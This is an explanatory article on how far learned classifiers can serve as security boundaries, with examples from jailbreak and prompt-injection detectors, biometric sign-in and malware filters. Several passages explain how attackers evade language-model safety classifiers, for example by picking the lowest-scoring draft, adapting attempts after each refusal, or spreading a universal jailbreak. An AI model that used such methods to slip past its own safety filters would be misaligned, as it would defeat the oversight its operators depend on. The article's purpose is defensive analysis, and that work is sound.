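# Learned Classifiers as Security Boundaries: Measured Robustness and Formal Guarantees

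## What a learned threshold decides and what a security boundary promises

A learned threshold classifier is a model that scores each input and blocks or allows it depending on whether the score passes a set limit. Engineers train the model on labeled examples until its scores roughly agree with the labels, instead of writing the scoring rule by hand. These classifiers unlock phones by recognizing faces, separate spam from other mail, and flag malicious software. Companies that run large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) also use them to catch two newer kinds of input, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safety rules. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, meant to make it act against its user.

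In each of these places, the classifier does a job that elsewhere belongs to a written rule that others can inspect, such as a password check or a permission list. The operator of a classifier can usually report how often it failed under test, but for most such systems nobody has a proof that they will not fail.

### Scores and the two ways to be wrong

Write f(x) for the score of an input x, with higher scores meaning more suspicion, and t for the threshold. The classifier blocks x when f(x) ≥ t and allows it otherwise. (A face matcher runs the other way round, since a high score there means a good match and opens the phone, but only the direction of the inequality changes.)

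The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Here are ten invented messages, five harmful and five harmless, with the decision on each at three thresholds.

| Score f(x) | True kind | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | block | block | block |
| 0.88 | harmful | block | block | block |
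| 0.74 | harmful | block | block | block |
| 0.62 | harmless | block | block | allow |
| 0.52 | harmful | block | block | allow |
| 0.40 | harmless | block | allow | allow |
| 0.31 | harmful | block | allow | allow |
| 0.22 | harmless | allow | allow | allow |
| 0.10 | harmless | allow | allow | allow |
| 0.05 | harmless | allow | allow | allow |
| **Miss rate** | | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| **False positive rate** | | 40% | 20% | 0% |

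At t = 0.3, the classifier blocks every harmful message and two of the five harmless ones. At t = 0.7, it blocks no harmless messages but lets two harmful ones through. No value of t brings both error rates to zero, because one harmless message (0.62) scores higher than two of the harmful ones, and changing t doesn't change how the messages rank.

For each miss rate an operator will tolerate, there is a lowest achievable false positive rate. A filter reaches it by blocking the inputs whose evidence is most typical of harmful cases relative to harmless ones. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies it to filters for AI agents, meaning language models that can send email, move money or edit files. Adding more filters that use the same information cannot lower the limit, but better information about each input can. The lemma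 assumes a fixed population of inputs, and that assumption matters a good deal when there is an attacker.

According to *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, operators usually set t by running the classifier on benign examples and picking a threshold that keeps false positives within a set limit. This procedure does not limit the miss rate.

### What Microsoft means by a boundary

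A security boundary is a point in a system that untrusted input or users must not cross without authorisation, and whose failure counts as a breach. Many protective measures do not meet that description. Microsoft states publicly which of its own do, and publishes the criteria its security team uses to decide whether a reported flaw in Windows gets a security update. If the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a fix or guidance where commercially reasonable. Otherwise, by default, Microsoft leaves the flaw for a later version of Windows.

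These criteria define a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Microsoft names ten, including those between ordinary programs and the kernel (the core of the operating system) and between one virtual machine and another. Each has a goal stated as a flat prohibition, for instance that a user cannot access or tamper with another user's code and data without authorisation. Only the separations Microsoft names count as boundaries. Microsoft excludes the separation between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, for example, on the ground that administrators can switch off security features anyway.

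Microsoft classes a further sixteen items as defence-in-depth. One is address space layout randomisation, which shuffles a program's memory so that an attacker cannot predict where things are. Such features make attacks harder, but they may have limitations by design, and Microsoft does not fix bypasses by default. It reasons that an attacker who bypasses one still needs something else, such as a flaw in a real boundary or a user to trick.

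Microsoft promises to repair these boundaries, not that they will hold. They sometimes fail, and the company releases fixes on the second Tuesday of every month. Each failure contradicts a stated goal, so an engineer can look for the code that departs from it. By contrast, the harmful message that scored 0.31 in the table got through at t = 0.5 without any malfunction. The classifier computed the score that its training had led it to compute, and the operator accepted a 20% miss rate by choosing that threshold.

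Learned components do not always fall into the weaker category. Microsoft lists Windows Hello, its sign-in system that covers face and fingerprint recognition, alongside disk encryption among the security features it intends to service. Its goal is as unqualified as those of the other features: an attacker cannot spoof, phish or breach the credential to impersonate a user. A vendor can therefore make a boundary-like commitment for a matcher that has an error rate. For AI systems in general, Microsoft has a separate severity classification, which rates the evasion of a model by what the attacker gains from it. Evasion that lets an attacker take another user's data with no click is rated critical. The classification lists harmful content under a separate heading, without severity ratings.

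An ordinary file permission shows how a written rule differs from a learned threshold. Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* describes how Windows decides whether a program may use a file. The program carries a token with the identities of its user and the user's groups, and the file normally carries a list of entries, each allowing or denying certain rights to someone. Windows reads the entries in order. It denies the request as soon as an entry denies any requested right to an identity in the token, and grants it once the entries read so far allow every requested right. If the list ends with any requested right still ungranted, Windows denies the request. If the file has no list, Windows gives everyone access. Anyone with the token and the list can work out the result on paper, even for a request that no program has ever made.

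Ray's running example, an assistant that handles a user's email and payments, has both sorts of rule. One policy caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day. The system can enforce this by keeping a running total for each recipient and refusing any transfer that would exceed the cap. Another policy forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. The list is simple to check, but there is no comparable procedure for checking whether an email contains personal information, so the system has to use a fallible classifier that compares a score with a threshold.

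### Four kinds of claim

People make quite different claims under the heading of "this filter is reliable", and the claims differ mostly in which inputs they cover.

| Kind of claim | Inputs it covers | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| By construction | every input | no transfer takes the day's total past the cap | correct code, a trustworthy clock |
| Certified | a defined set of inputs | every input within a stated distance of this one stays blocked | a proof about this particular model |
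| Statistical | inputs drawn from a known distribution | at most 1% of new harmful inputs get through, on average | new inputs coming from the same source as the old ones |
| Measured | the attacks somebody tried | 3 of 500 attempts succeeded | the skill and effort of the testers |

A guarantee by construction still depends on assumptions, but not on assumptions about which requests will arrive. For example, the daily cap on transfers fails if the clock that starts each new day is wrong.

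Suppose someone proves that a model's score never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input. This certificate guarantees that an input scoring t + 0.2 stays blocked under every change of size up to 0.2/L. It covers a whole neighbourhood of inputs, including ones that no attacker has thought of yet. It does not cover larger changes, and it is useful only if the size of a change tracks something people care about. That is more or less true for images, since a small shift in pixel values leaves the picture looking the same, but it is mostly untrue for text, where changing one word can turn a question into a threat. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) treats the lack of a tractable and meaningful neighbourhood around a piece of text as an open problem.

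Microsoft (2025) uses a coarser division for its protections against prompt injection. It separates deterministic defences, which come with "hard guarantees" that a particular attack will not succeed, from probabilistic ones, which make success less likely. Microsoft counts its own injection detector, Prompt Shields, as probabilistic. The detector is a classifier trained on known techniques. Microsoft attributes the uncertainty in probabilistic defences to randomness in the system, which seems to me only a partial explanation.

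A classifier can always return the same score for the same input and still offer no guarantee, because nobody can predict which inputs it will receive.

### Why training alone yields only a measurement

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what must hold, and "harmful" is hard to specify. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define security for AI systems the way cryptographers do, as a game against an adversary with stated powers. A system counts as secure if no efficient adversary gains more than a negligible advantage. They assume a predicate that returns true or false for each result according to whether it is helpful and harmless. They acknowledge problems with this assumption, since users and societies disagree about what is harmless, and they hold that neither correctness nor usefulness has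 an algorithmic definition for general-purpose systems. Kezins and colleagues find the same problem in guardrail classifiers, the learned filters that screen what goes into or comes out of a language model, and write that harmful behaviour has no natural specification over text.

Even if the definition were settled, training would not enforce it. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error on a finite set of labelled examples, and does not directly constrain the score on any other input. Those examples cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^94 texts of just twenty pieces. Models often give sensible scores to texts outside their training data, which is why people use them, but the evidence for this comes from testing on more samples and only covers inputs that resemble those samples.

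A miss rate is the probability P(f(X) < t) that a harmful input X drawn at random scores below the threshold, so each input counts in proportion to how often it turns up. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so a security boundary fails if the attacker can find any harmful x with f(x) < t. Even a classifier with a miss rate of one in a million must have some harmful inputs below its threshold, and an attacker who finds one can send it every time. How hard it is to find one is a separate question, subject to geometric and computational limits.

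The remaining option is red-teaming, in which authorised people or programs attack the classifier and report the attack success rate. This is the share of attempts that achieve their goal under a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. As Kezins and colleagues point out, red-teaming rules out only the attacks that the testers tried.

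### A guarantee from 999 examples

With some extra work, an operator can also get a statistical claim from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any model's scores into a statement with a provable error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) includes a version that calibrates within a single class, which for a filter would be the harmful inputs.

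Suppose we score 999 harmful examples that were not used in training and set the threshold t to the tenth-lowest score. The classifier misses a new harmful example if its score falls below t, which happens exactly when the new score is among the ten lowest of all 1,000. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the thousand might have come is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. The chance of a miss is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%, and ties can only lower it. Because the ranks are uniform, the method needs no further assumptions about the distribution, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

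By the same reasoning, t is the k-th lowest score among n harmful examples, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down and α is the target miss rate.

The bound holds even if the classifier is poor. If its scores are replaced with random numbers, the bound still holds, but the threshold blocks about 99% of all inputs, including harmless ones. Too few harmful examples cause a similar problem. A 1% target needs at least 99 of them; with 98, k is zero, and the only threshold sure to respect the bound is one that blocks every input. Ray tested 23 language-model judges on a set containing 35 harmful instructions. Half of 35 leaves 17 or 18 for calibration, but a 5% target needs 19, so every judge's threshold blocked all inputs. At a 10% target, one judge missed 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

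The 1% is also an average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. The true miss rate varies from set to set, and Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution. For 999 examples and a 1% target, this is Beta(10, 990), which has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 1%, and about 7% produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 1.5%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) analyses the badly unlucky draws in their own right, since the standard guarantee controls only the mean.

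### What an attacker does to the guarantee

Exchangeability can fail even without an attacker. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies conformal calibration to legitimate email to bound the false positive rate. With a threshold calibrated to 1% on mail from the Enron archive, one classifier wrongly flagged 2.1% of the legitimate mail in a different collection, or about 17 of 801 messages instead of the eight expected at 1%. Another classifier flagged only 0.6% of the same mail, but the bound is no longer guaranteed for either classifier.

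An attacker can break the exchangeability assumption by selection alone, which is worse than a change of source. Suppose an attacker writes a hundred typical harmful messages, each exchangeable with the 999 in the calibration set, scores them all on a copy of the classifier, and submits the one with the lowest score. Each draft alone satisfies the assumption, but the submitted message doesn't, because the attacker picked it for its low score. It is no longer equally likely to hold any rank among the thousand. An adaptive attacker, one who designs attempts against the particular defence in place, can go further and write messages that resemble nothing in the calibration set. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on prompt-injection detectors, cites work in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over months as attacks evolved.

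Calibration can bound false positives more dependably than missed harmful messages, because people who send ordinary mail are not trying to get it blocked. *ConformalGuard* notes that attacks on the harmful messages leave a bound on false positives intact, and it expressly excludes adversarial robustness from its guarantee. Tampering with the calibration data could still break the bound. Calibration is therefore an awkward fit for a security filter, because a breach depends less on false positives than on missed harmful messages.

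Ray shows that calibration can account for an attacker if the effect of the attacker's tampering has a proven bound. Suppose the attacker can tamper with what the judge reads only up to some limit, and this can raise the chance of a miss by at most η, whatever the threshold. A filter calibrated to a 1% miss rate then has a miss rate of at most 1% + η under attack. Calibrating to 1% − η instead restores the original bound but produces more false positives. This requires a proof that η is smaller than 1%, which testing attacks can't provide because it only gives a lower bound on η. Without such a proof, Ray writes, naive calibration "is not a security boundary".

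### From a rate per attempt to the chance of a breach

Even a miss rate that holds applies to a single attempt, and attackers rarely stop at one. If each attempt gets through with probability β and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of H attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With β = 1%, that chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, 63% after 100, and above 99% after 500. The attacker with a hundred drafts has the same chance by sending only the lowest-scoring one as by sending them all, because that draft gets through whenever any of the hundred would have.

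Working backwards is just as discouraging. To hold the chance of a breach to 1% over a hundred attempts, a simple method is to divide the allowance and calibrate each attempt to 0.01%, which Ray uses because it needs no independence between attempts. By the rule above, that takes at least 9,999 harmful examples. (Calibrating on whole sequences of actions avoids the division, if one can collect enough comparable sequences.)

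The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Without that assumption, a 1% success rate per attempt is compatible with any overall chance of success from 1% to 100% over a hundred attempts. Someone who picks a single typical message and submits it a hundred times to a classifier that always returns the same score has a 1% chance of success in total, because every submission gets the same result. Someone who has a hundred phrasings, exactly one of which works, and tries them all in random order also has a 1% chance on each attempt, but is certain to succeed by the end.

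Real attackers also depart from the formula because they choose each attempt based on what happened in the last one. They can learn something about where the threshold lies from a refusal. They can repeat a success or pass it on, and if it is a universal jailbreak (one prompting strategy that defeats a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain), the miss rate for everyone who has it is close to 100% from then on. The effect of a block also depends on how the system responds to it. Ray constructs two systems with identical error rates and identical logs when no filter is running. A block ends the episode safely in one system but prompts a new violation in the other, which the filter must also catch. An operator cannot determine which system is running by testing the classifier on stored examples, however many are used.

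## Biometric matching: a threshold accepted on measured error rates

Standards bodies accept a learned threshold for biometric sign-in based on measured error rates, without a proof. They limit those error rates, specify how laboratories measure them, and restrict what an attacker can gain from the remaining errors.

A matcher decides whether two samples come from the same person. When someone sets up face unlock, a neural network typically turns pictures of their face into a list of numbers, which the device stores as a reference. At each later attempt, the network turns a new picture into another list, and the matcher computes a similarity score from the distance between the two lists. It accepts if the score reaches the threshold. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, so that lists from pictures of the same person are much closer together than lists from pictures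 of different people. Fingerprint matchers may work from the positions of features in the ridges, but they also compare a score with a threshold.

A password check can require an exact match, but a face matcher has to allow for variation in lighting, angle and sensor noise between captures. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that it rejects. In the terms used for filters, a false match is a miss and a false non-match is a false positive. Operators usually favour a low false match rate, since a genuine user who is rejected can try again or sign in another way.

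The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets sign-in requirements for federal agencies. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, with one fixed threshold for everyone. They also recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. Laboratories have to measure these rates on volunteers because there is no specification of which arrays of pixels show a given person.

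### What the rate for strangers leaves out

The 1 in 10,000 figure applies to zero-effort impostors, people who present their own face or finger to someone else's device. In a presentation attack, the attacker instead shows the sensor an artefact, such as a printed photo, a mask or a replica fingerprint. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in components, also measures a false accept rate on zero-effort impostors. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) warns that this rate gives no information about how a system behaves under a dedicated attack.

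A stranger's face usually scores low because it differs from the owner's. A good mask copies the features the matcher compares, so it can score as high as some of the owner's own samples. A threshold high enough to reject the mask would then also reject those samples.

Many systems therefore add a second classifier for presentation attack detection (liveness detection), which scores whether the sample comes from a live person. This classifier has its own threshold and errors. NIST requires this detection for faces, recommends it for irises and fingerprints, and forbids voice matching.

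The false match rate depends on the choice of impostors even when nobody uses an artefact. The US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally recently tested how well 16 commercial systems match a selfie to an identity document. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the test used 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's error rate was 11 times higher with demographically similar impostors, and that only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against them. One vendor, Shufti, reports its own results as 146 false matches in about 7.9 million comparisons overall (roughly 1 in 54,000) and 50 in about 250,000 comparisons between demographically similar people (roughly 1 in 5,000).

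### Measuring attacks one instrument at a time

ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is the international standard for testing attack detection. It defines a species as a class of artefacts that share a production method but copy different people, such as fake fingerprints made with the same mould-and-material recipe. Laboratories report a separate acceptance rate for each species.

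An example from ISO/IEC shows how an average across species can mislead. One detector catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. Another catches 85% of the attacks from every species. The first has the higher average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past it every time.

For a FIDO Alliance certificate, a laboratory enrols 15 people and picks 14 species, four of them tailored to the technology under test. It makes one artefact per person per species, 210 in all, and presents each one ten times, for 150 presentations per species. The product fails if any species exceeds the limit. The certification levels for components such as phone sensors are as follows.

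| Level | People in the test with strangers | False accept limit | False reject limit | Attack acceptance limit, per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

FIDO's BioLevel 2+ allows an acceptance rate for presentation attacks 700 times the rate it allows for strangers. A product can pass even if it accepts ten of the 150 presentations for every type of artefact. NIST also recommends an acceptance rate below 7% for presentation attacks. The FIDO tests concentrate on attacks that need little expertise.

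Some laboratories set tighter limits and cap the cost of the attack. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the company's Level 2 test of liveness detection used five species (types of spoof), 750 presentations and at most $300 of material per species, and allowed 1% of attacks to succeed. The cost cap is part of the threat model, so a pass is little evidence that a system would resist an attacker with $3,000.

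### Thirty thousand comparisons from 245 people

If the true false match rate is p, the chance of seeing no false match in n independent comparisons between strangers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, because any larger p would make a test with no false matches even less likely. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 comparisons with no false matches.

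Laboratories compare every person in a test with every other, so 245 people form 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. The FIDO Alliance takes its minimum of 245 people from this calculation. If each person could appear in only one pair, 30,000 pairs would require 60,000 people. The alliance's pass mark uses an 80% upper confidence bound on the error rate. With no errors in n pairs, this bound is 1.61/n, or about 0.005% for 29,890 pairs. A matcher whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about a one-in-five chance of passing with an 80% bound, compared with one in twenty with a 95% bound. The alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by bad luck.

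The 29,890 pairs are not independent trials, because each person appears in 244 of them. Suppose one person in 200 has a face that the matcher confuses with 5% of strangers, and no other pairs match. The actual false match rate is then about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. A group of 245 people has a 29% chance of including no such person, and the laboratory would then record no errors. If the pairs were independent, the chance of recording no errors at that rate would be about one in three million.

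Correlation doesn't bias the measured rate, but it makes the uncertainty larger than 3/n suggests. One cautious approach is to divide the 245 people into 122 pairs, with no one in more than one pair. If the laboratory recruited people independently, these pairs are independent trials, and the bound is 3/122, or about 2.5%. Without an assumption about how false matches cluster, 245 people can't support a much better bound. False matches from real matchers presumably cluster far less than in the worst case, but a test with no errors provides no evidence of how they cluster.

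When a test does produce errors, the FIDO procedure accounts for the correlation with a bootstrap, a method from ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric performance testing. The laboratory draws 245 people at random from its 245 volunteers, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It also redraws each person's comparisons, then recalculates the false accept rate, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The matcher passes if the upper 80% limit of these rates is below 1 in 10,000. If a few people cause most of the errors, the recalculated rates vary widely and the upper limit rises.

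In a simulation with 298,900 comparisons, the FIDO Alliance found that a matcher could make 23 errors and still pass. The simulation scattered errors at random, so a real matcher whose errors cluster would be allowed fewer. If a matcher makes no errors, every bootstrap resample also has none, so the bootstrap can't estimate how far the true error rate might be above zero. The FIDO rules then use the rule of three, which ignores the correlation between comparisons.

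Smaller tests support much weaker claims. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports a measured false accept rate of 0% for a fingerprint sensor. The minimum test at Level 2 has 25 subjects, who form 300 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a test with no false accepts would only support a rate below 1%.

Attack tests have the same problem, because a species' 150 presentations come from only 15 artefacts. If all 150 fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the attack success rate. But if each artefact either always works or never does, there are only 15 independent trials, and the bound is about 18%.

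### Why a measured rate is tolerable here

Limits on attempts cap a stranger's chance of getting in. NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has attack detection that meets its requirements. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt and switch off biometric sign-in after 50 failures, or 100 with attack detection. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a random stranger's chance of getting in is at most 0.05% over five attempts and 1% over a hundred, whether or not the attempts are independent.

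The same limits are much less effective against a mask. If each presentation has a 7% chance of success and the presentations are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 52%, and an attacker with a working artefact may need only one presentation.

The main protection against masks is that the attacker also needs the device. NIST permits biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a cryptographic key. To exploit a weak matcher, a thief has to take the phone, make an artefact of its owner, and succeed within the allowed number of attempts. The artefact won't open anyone else's phone, whereas a universal jailbreak works for anyone who receives it. NIST similarly recommends comparing samples on the user's own device because central verifiers have more potential for large-scale attacks.

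NIST limits the role of biometrics for several reasons. Biometric comparison is probabilistic, whereas the other factors are deterministic, and the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation. Faces and fingerprints also aren't secret, because anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch. Users must always have a non-biometric alternative, so those wrongly rejected under a strict threshold have another way to authenticate.

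### Recent tests of attack detection

Later in the same Homeland Security rally, testers ran presentation attacks against 12 passive systems, which analyse a captured image or video, and six active ones, which ask the user to do something such as blink. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that, among the passive systems, eight kept false alarms on genuine users within the set limits, but only one met the limit on missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged under 0.5% of genuine users. Half of the active systems met the limit on missed attacks. One of them missed no attacks but narrowly exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms.

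Results also varied by type of attack. The vendor Aware says its passive system blocked every attack in one of the test's classes, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, but that system was not the one that met the overall limit.

False alarms can rise sharply when conditions change. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive detectors on 634 paid volunteers, using three phone models. The vendors had set their products to flag 1% of genuine users. In office light with staff guiding the capture, seven products flagged fewer than 3% on all three phones. Only four did when volunteers took automatic selfies without help, and only one did in near-darkness. Another product flagged nobody in office light but 66% of genuine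 users in the dark on one of the phones.

A conformal threshold fails in the same way when mail arrives from a new source. Howard and colleagues did not measure missed attacks, but loosening the threshold to reject fewer genuine users would also let more attacks through.

### Attack instruments nobody has made yet

All these tests use artefacts that already exist. According to ISO/IEC, adding volunteers to an ordinary matching test, or replacing them all, shouldn't change the error rates much. Attack tests have no comparable population to sample from. Varying the materials, thickness, moisture and manufacture of fake fingerprints can define tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical analysis of them would require hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still wouldn't apply to the next new material. Even for a known species, a more skilled tester may achieve a higher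 success rate.

In FIDO certification, laboratories must give vendors the recipes and materials for the chosen attack species well before the test, so a vendor can prepare for exactly those attacks. Withholding them would make the test harder. Howard and colleagues favour new or sequestered data for evaluating commercial systems, since developers can train on public datasets, and they note that one public dataset, from 2018, already came with protocols for unseen attack media. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) adds another unfamiliar instrument for testing how well detectors generalise. A detector that catches nylon masks without having trained on them has shown some ability to generalise, but nobody knows how closely future attack instruments will resemble nylon masks.

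A public comment in a NIST collection (2020) distinguishes static threats, for which testers can specify a bounded set of tests, from attacks that keep changing, such as those using stolen or synthetic digital material. For static threats, it suggests a 0.1% acceptance rate measured over at least 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, even 1,000 independent tests with no successful attack would only support an upper bound of about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and only for the attack instruments tested.

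A more modest option is to rate the attacker instead of sampling all possible attacks. An ISO/IEC metric reports the success rate of the most successful species available at a given attack potential. Attack potential combines the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. An evaluator can then state how much effort the best known attack requires. That figure can fall as soon as someone finds a cheaper material, even if the matcher and its threshold stay the same.

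## Malware and spam classifiers: proving chosen properties of a learned model

Malware, like harmful text, has no exact specification, but researchers can still prove narrower properties of a learned malware filter, some of which hold for every possible input. The best-known property addresses attacks that add harmless content to a malicious file or message until the filter lets it through.

This kind of attack is more than twenty years old. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how Lowd and Meek got spam past filters by adding "good words" that the filters associated with legitimate mail. Other researchers later inserted content into malicious PDFs and lowered their scores on the PDFrate detector from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. In 2019, researchers got malware past a commercial learned antivirus engine by adding benign material to the malware. Additions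 work because a model trained on both malicious and harmless files usually learns to lower the score for features that are common in harmless ones.

### A score that additions cannot lower

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) uses a classifier whose malware score never falls when features are added to a program. Each program is described by a vector x, where x_i is 1 if the program has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and f(x) is its score. The notation x ≤ x′ means that x′ has every feature that x has. A classifier is monotonic if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

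For a linear score, the proof takes a few lines. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, with no negative weights, and suppose x ≤ x′. Then

f(x′) − f(x) = w₁(x′₁ − x₁) + … + w_d(x′_d − x_d).

Each bracket is 0 or 1 and each weight is at least 0, so the sum can't be negative. If f(x) ≥ t, then f(x′) ≥ t, so a program the filter blocks stays blocked whatever features the attacker adds. The proof doesn't depend on where inputs come from, and it holds even if the attacker knows every weight.

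In this invented example, two models score a program on three features, with a threshold of 5. The ordinary model adds 4 points for overwriting many files, adds 2 for being packed (compressed in a way that hides the program's contents) and subtracts 3 for importing a printing library. The monotonic model uses weights of 4, 2 and 0 for the same features.

| Program | Features | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
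|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | overwrites files, packed | 6, block | 6, block |
| The same ransomware, padded | all three | 3, allow | 6, block |
| Harmless document converter | all three | 3, allow | 6, block |

The last row shows a drawback of the guarantee. A monotonic classifier has to score the converter at least as high as any malware whose features the converter also has. Raising the threshold to 7 would let through both the converter and the ransomware.

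A monotonic model can be nonlinear. Incer and colleagues used XGBoost, which trains many small decision trees, adds up their outputs, and can keep each tree monotonic during training. A sum of monotonic functions is monotonic, so the guarantee holds for the whole model. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the same idea to the log of a running program, where further log lines cannot lower the score.

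### Deciding what an attacker can change

The guarantee is useful only if the features are hard for attackers to remove. Incer and colleagues kept eight of 13 feature categories from an earlier detector. They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, for example, because an attacker can easily move to another server.

They also had to recode some of the features they kept. An attacker can strip Microsoft's signature from a program but can't add one to malware, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. Switching from one packing tool to another would turn one feature off and another on, so they merged the features for all packing tools into one.

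Incer and colleagues tested the monotonic classifier on scans of about 1.1 million programs, training on scans from before a given date and testing on the next 40,000. Over five such dates, an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotonic classifier caught 61.9% at 1.0%. They call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The two classifiers differ in their features as well as in the constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each.

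An operator can recover most of the loss by running a monotonic classifier alongside an ordinary one and blocking any program that either flags. In one test, the monotonic classifier caught 56% of malware and the ordinary one caught 69%. Together they caught 73%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Attackers who can only add features cannot hide the 56% that the monotonic classifier caught, but they may be able to hide the 17% that only the ordinary one caught.

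Microsoft credits this work in its account of monotonic models and reports that attackers routinely add clean features to malware. To evade a monotonic model, they would have to remove malicious features instead.

### Five properties that a solver can check

Monotonicity helps little with features that an attacker can either raise or lower, such as the share of an account's tweets that contain links. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) define four more properties and train classifiers that provably have them. These properties are global, meaning they hold for all pairs of inputs. Most earlier work proved local properties, which hold around particular test examples, but an attacker can choose an input far from any of those examples.

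In the table, F(x) is the score and p(x) is that score converted to a probability. The filter blocks x when F(x) ≥ 0. Low-cost features are those an attacker can change with little time, effort or money.

| Property | What must hold for all x and x′ |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If x_j ≤ x′_j and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′) |
| Stability | If only feature j differs, the two scores differ by at most c |
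| High confidence | If only low-cost features differ and p(x) ≥ 0.98, then F(x′) ≥ 0 |
| Redundancy | If only low-cost features differ, at least one of several groups of them is unchanged, and p(x) ≥ 0.98, then F(x′) ≥ 0 |
| Small neighbourhood | If no feature differs by more than ε of its standard deviations, the two scores differ by at most cε |

How much protection a property gives depends on its constants. For Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues set the stability constant c to 8, so changing one stable feature could still unblock any account that scores below 8. Under the usual logistic conversion, a score of 8 is a spam probability of 99.97%. The high-confidence property starts to give protection at a score of about 3.9.

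Some of the specifications are based on market prices. The researchers collected 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. They therefore required that, all else being equal, a longer name never lowers the score, so an attacker who wants a lower score has to pay for a short name. An attacker with enough money can still evade the classifier.

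The classifier is a collection of if-then rules. Each rule compares some features with fixed limits and adds a number to the score if all its conditions hold. There are finitely many limits, so the infinitely many possible inputs fall into finitely many groups, and all inputs in a group get the same score. An integer linear programming solver can search for a pair of inputs that breaks the property. If it proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for every input. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample.

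In one illustration, the classifier detects cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The specification requires that more background workers (scripts running in parallel) never make a site look safer. The solver finds that the classifier rates a site with one worker as more suspicious than an otherwise identical site with three. The training program adds a constraint that rules out this counterexample, retrains the classifier under all the constraints collected so far, and calls the solver again. The loop ends when the solver finds no more counterexamples. It fails if no classifier with the current rules satisfies all the constraints, but Chen and colleagues obtained classifiers with the specified properties in their experiments. The median training time was 25 minutes on the smallest dataset and three days on the largest, compared with about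 a minute for ordinary trees.

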